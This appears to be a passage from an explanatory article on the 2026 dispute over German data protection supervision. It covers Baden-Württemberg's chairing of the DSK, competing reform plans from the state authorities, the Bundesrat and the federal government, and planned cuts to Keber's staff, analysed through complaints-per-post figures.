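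A car dealer had to pay a fine of 120,000 euros over discarded copies of identity documents, while a police officer had to pay 3,500 euros for searching a register for private reasons. The officer was personally liable because someone who uses an official database for private ends is no longer acting for the police.

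## The 2026 chairmanship and the dispute over staff cuts

In 2026 it was Baden-Württemberg's turn to chair the DSK, so Keber's authority had to organise the conference while complaints were piling up. That year, the federal government drew up plans to take the supervision of business away from the states, and the state government moved to cut Keber's staff by 40 percent.

### What the chair can and cannot do

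The DSK has 18 members: the federal commissioner, two authorities from Bavaria and one from each of the other 15 states. They adopt resolutions, decisions, guidance papers and statements, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Grundrechte wahren* (2025). The chair changes every year, and Berlin held it before Baden-Württemberg. The chairing authority organises meetings, votes and written procedures, and answers questions from the press.

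As chair, Keber can work towards a common position but cannot impose one on the other members. *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (2026), a joint reform paper by the state data protection authorities, explains that the conference works mostly informally. Members normally apply what the majority has decided, but an authority with serious objections can opt out if it explains them in a formal vote.

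Good organisation still matters, because the German authorities sometimes have to agree within 24 hours on a position for discussions at European level. The yearly change of chair makes this harder, because each new team has to learn how to run the conference and its experience is largely lost when its term ends.

One of the main subjects of the year is the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's package of November 2025 to amend the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws. Keber accepts some simplifications but opposes settling basic questions in a fast procedure. The state authorities jointly describe purpose limitation, the weighing of all interests, consent, and people's rights to intervene as the core of data protection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects this core, so in their view even the EU legislature cannot change it freely. For example, a new rule on "compatible"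 purposes could allow a shop to use addresses collected for deliveries to predict what its customers will buy, but the rule would have to give equal weight to the customers' interests and the shop's.

### The myths in the Stuttgart Impulses

The state authorities unanimously adopted the Stuttgart Impulses on 18 June 2026, alongside the 111th meeting of the DSK, according to BlnBDI's *Landesdatenschutzbehörden verabschieden „Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes“* (2026). Keber was chair at the time, but the document is a joint text, not a record of his personal views. It is also not a DSK resolution, because the federal commissioner did not adopt it, although the state authorities write in several places that "the DSK" supports or is preparing something.

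The first part disputes five "myths" about data protection supervision. One is that politicians can organise it however they like. The authorities answer that under the constitution only the states can supervise their own public bodies and municipalities, and that the states are generally also responsible for medical care, research, schools, culture and the media. Germany would therefore still need 16 state authorities, and a way to coordinate them, even if the federal commissioner took over the supervision of all businesses.

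Two other myths are about efficiency. Germany's authorities received well over 60,000 complaints in 2025, more than half of them about the private sector. Staff have to examine each one individually, so moving the complaints to the federal commissioner in Bonn would mean moving the staff and the money too. The authorities also point to the thousands of individual consultations they gave on request in 2025, which mainly benefited small and medium-sized companies.

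The authorities also reject the claim that Germany interprets the GDPR especially strictly. In the few German cases that reached the EU Court of Justice, the judges mostly read the law more strictly than the German authorities had. For example, the court found that the credit agency Schufa's scores can count as automated decisions about people, which the GDPR allows only within narrow limits.

The answer to the last myth, that the authorities contradict each other, is less convincing. The authorities cite the small number of cases that reach the Federal Administrative Court as evidence that their practice is uniform. But a company may follow an unwelcome decision because a lawsuit would take years. Hamburg's authority and Keber's also give companies different answers on whether language models contain personal data. Later in the paper, the authorities call parallel checks of similar cases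 a significant efficiency problem.

### What the state authorities want to change

Their main proposal is to write the DSK into the Federal Data Protection Act and make its majority decisions binding. This would end the right to opt out, but only where the same law applies throughout Germany. A permanent office would take over organisational work from the rotating chair.

Under a "one for all" principle, the result of one authority's check would bind all the others. If a software company sold the same payroll program to firms in ten states, for example, one authority would examine it, whereas today several might do so separately.

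The authorities would also give the federal commissioner new tasks. These include handling cases against companies outside the EU that target people in Germany, such as the Canadian pen-holder shop in Keber's 2017 workshop, and advising providers of data services that many users across the country depend on. A single online portal would accept enquiries and pass them to the responsible authority. The DSK is also working on a shared database of decisions, though publishing fines would require a change in the law.

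The paper ends with suggestions for the GDPR itself. The authorities want simpler rules for companies that process data on behalf of others. They would consider easing some rules for low-risk processing, as long as riskier processing could face stricter ones. They also want to make manufacturers responsible for their products, as the AI Act does. This would close the gap in Article 25, which does not bind manufacturers.

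The authorities also want permission to prioritise complaints, so that they have more time for risky processing and for supporting new technology. This matters for the later dispute over Keber's staff because, even without cuts, the authorities no longer think it sensible to give every complaint the same attention.

### The Bundesrat's bill and the federal plan

The state authorities had an ally in Hamburg, which proposed a similar reform in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. According to the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), the digital affairs committee supported the bill, but the home affairs committee, which had the lead, could not agree on a recommendation. On 10 July the full chamber decided to introduce the bill in the Bundestag anyway, according to its *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)* (2026).

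The bill would keep the federal structure but reduce duplicate checks. Like the Stuttgart Impulses, it includes binding majority decisions and the "one for all" principle. Groups of affiliated companies and research projects that span several states would also each deal with a single authority. In the explanation printed for the Bundestag, the Bundesrat concedes that the current structure can lead to inconsistent application of the law, which the state authorities had called a myth a few weeks earlier.

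According to Scheibchen (2026), in *Baden-Württemberg will massiv beim Datenschutz kürzen*, the federal government welcomed the bill in principle but had two legal objections. The German constitution largely keeps federal and state administration separate, and EU law requires each supervisory authority to be completely independent. Binding votes could conflict with both requirements. If the federal commissioner and other states outvoted Keber, they would decide how he must treat a company in Stuttgart. Limiting the votes to uniform national law would keep them from affecting state law, but Keber would still have to follow a decision he considers wrong.

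On 2 December the federal cabinet adopted key points for a much more radical reform. The federal commissioner would supervise business "as completely as possible", while the states would keep their own public bodies and non-commercial private organisations such as clubs. The cabinet wants to do this without the Bundesrat's consent, relying on federal powers over economic and labour law, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*. The three plans compare as follows:

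| | Stuttgart Impulses | Bundesrat bill | Federal key points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of business | States, with a few tasks moved to the federal commissioner | States | Federal commissioner, as far as possible |
| The DSK | In federal law, with a permanent office | In federal law | In federal law, with an office at the federal commissioner |
| Companies active in several states | One authority's check binds the others | The same, plus one contact for affiliated companies | One federal authority |

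In *Reform der Datenschutzaufsicht im Kabinett* (2026), the federal government promises more uniform law and relief for companies. A company with branches in several states would find it easier to deal with one authority. But the line between commercial and non-commercial is unclear. Cornelißen gives the example of a club that also runs a business. A private hospital raises a similar problem, since it is a company but provides medical care, which the state authorities consider a matter for the states.

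The cost is just as uncertain. *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (Dachwitz, 2026) gives two estimates. The state authorities once estimated that the federal commissioner's office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal commissioner at the time, expected to need only a high two-digit to low three-digit number of extra posts. The key points contain no figure and depend on funding.

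The state commissioners responded jointly that the plan was legally untenable and expensive, and would cause considerable legal uncertainty during the transition. In LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Landesdatenschutzaufsichten kritisieren Eckpunktepapier der Bundesregierung* (2026), they recommended the Stuttgart Impulses and the Bundesrat's bill instead. They have an obvious interest in keeping their responsibilities, but the federal plan does lack a staffing figure, which is a real weakness.

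### The staff cuts

Baden-Württemberg's Greens and CDU announced deep cuts to Keber's office in their coalition agreement of May 2026, without waiting for the federal reform. By the end of August, the CDU was publicly calling the office bloated and oversized, with nearly 70 posts, some of them highly paid (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Datenschutz in BW*, 2026).

Under the draft budget for 2027, the authority would lose 27 of its 67.5 posts, or 40 percent, by 2029, while the rest of the central administration would lose 5 percent. Digitalcourage, a German digital rights group, writes in its critical article *Baden-Württemberg* (2026) that 5.5 posts would go in 2027 and the rest in 2028 and 2029. The group also writes that 42 posts would remain, but 67.5 minus 27 is 40.5.

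In October, Keber protested the planned savings in a statement, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Mehr Aufgaben, größere Arbeitslast, viel weniger Personal* (2026), whose title describes them as a violation of EU law. He said the cut would take a "chainsaw" to the GDPR's right to complain and that the government was abandoning his authority and the people who turn to it.

A petition against the cuts followed later that month. It includes a comparison of the states that ranks Baden-Württemberg last, with 6.01 posts per million inhabitants. According to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Geplante Stellenkürzung* (2026), associations and legal experts also objected, arguing that the plan breaches the constitution and EU law.

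The finance committee of the Landtag still approved the authority's budget on 12 November. As of 5 December, the Landtag plans to hold the final vote on the whole budget on 16 December.

### The arguments for and against

The state government justifies the cuts by saying that Germany is going to pool data protection supervision. This argument has some basis, since the federal and state governments agreed in December 2025 to reform the supervision of the private sector by the end of 2027, and the federal cabinet has since proposed taking over most of it. If Keber no longer had to supervise companies, he would need fewer staff. The timing could also fit, because most of the posts would disappear only in 2028 and 2029, and a spokesman for the federal commissioner considers a transfer feasible from 2028.

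But the federal plan is not yet a bill, and Keber has to supervise the same companies until a law takes effect. The first 5.5 posts would be cut in 2027, before any transfer is likely. The Bundesrat's bill would not justify the cut either, because its drafters expect savings for business but no significant change in the administration's workload.

The CDU's claim that the authority is oversized does not depend on a federal reform. It has some support, since the Landtag has doubled the number of posts since the GDPR took effect in 2018. The petition's comparison is weaker evidence against the CDU than it looks, because every state authority needs a head, a legal team and technical experts, and a large state can spread these over more people. Still, last place in that comparison is hard to reconcile with "bloated", especially after such a steep rise in complaints.

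Keber bases his legal argument on the GDPR, which requires member states to give supervisory authorities the staff, technology and money they need to work effectively. He says his duties remain and have become more complex, partly because companies and ministries need advice on AI. He therefore considers six additional posts essential. The GDPR does not set a minimum number of posts, so a court would have to decide whether the authority could still work effectively. Staff cuts would be much easier to defend after duties had actually been transferred than before.

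### The load per post

Dividing complaints by posts gives a rough idea of the problem. In 2024 the authority probably had 70.5 posts, including three temporary ones.

| | Complaints | Posts | Complaints per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,034 | 70.5 | 57 |
| 2025 | 7,673 | 67.5 | 114 |
| 2025 complaints after the first cut | 7,673 | 62 | 124 |
| 2025 complaints after the full cut | 7,673 | 40.5 | 189 |
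| 2025 complaints with six more posts | 7,673 | 73.5 | 104 |

The workload per post doubled between 2024 and 2025, almost entirely because of the complaints. The full cut would raise it by another two-thirds if nothing else changed. Even with the six posts Keber wants, it would stay far above its 2024 level.

The ratio is an incomplete measure of workload because many of the staff do not handle complaints, but advise ministries, examine technology or deal with freedom of information. The table also omits the 4,059 reports of data breaches that the authority received in 2025. But some complaints take an hour and others take months, so twice as many complaints need not mean twice as much work. The staff figures are also for approved posts, some of which may be vacant.

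Most importantly, the figure of 189 complaints per post is based on all the complaints staying in Stuttgart. If half of the 2025 complaints moved to the federal commissioner, there would be about 95 for each of the 40.5 posts, fewer than in 2025. The government's plan could therefore work in theory, provided that the federal reform takes effect and the complaints are transferred before the staff are cut.

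Keber would still be responsible for the state's ministries, schools and police, so critics of the cut also point to the police's Palantir software.
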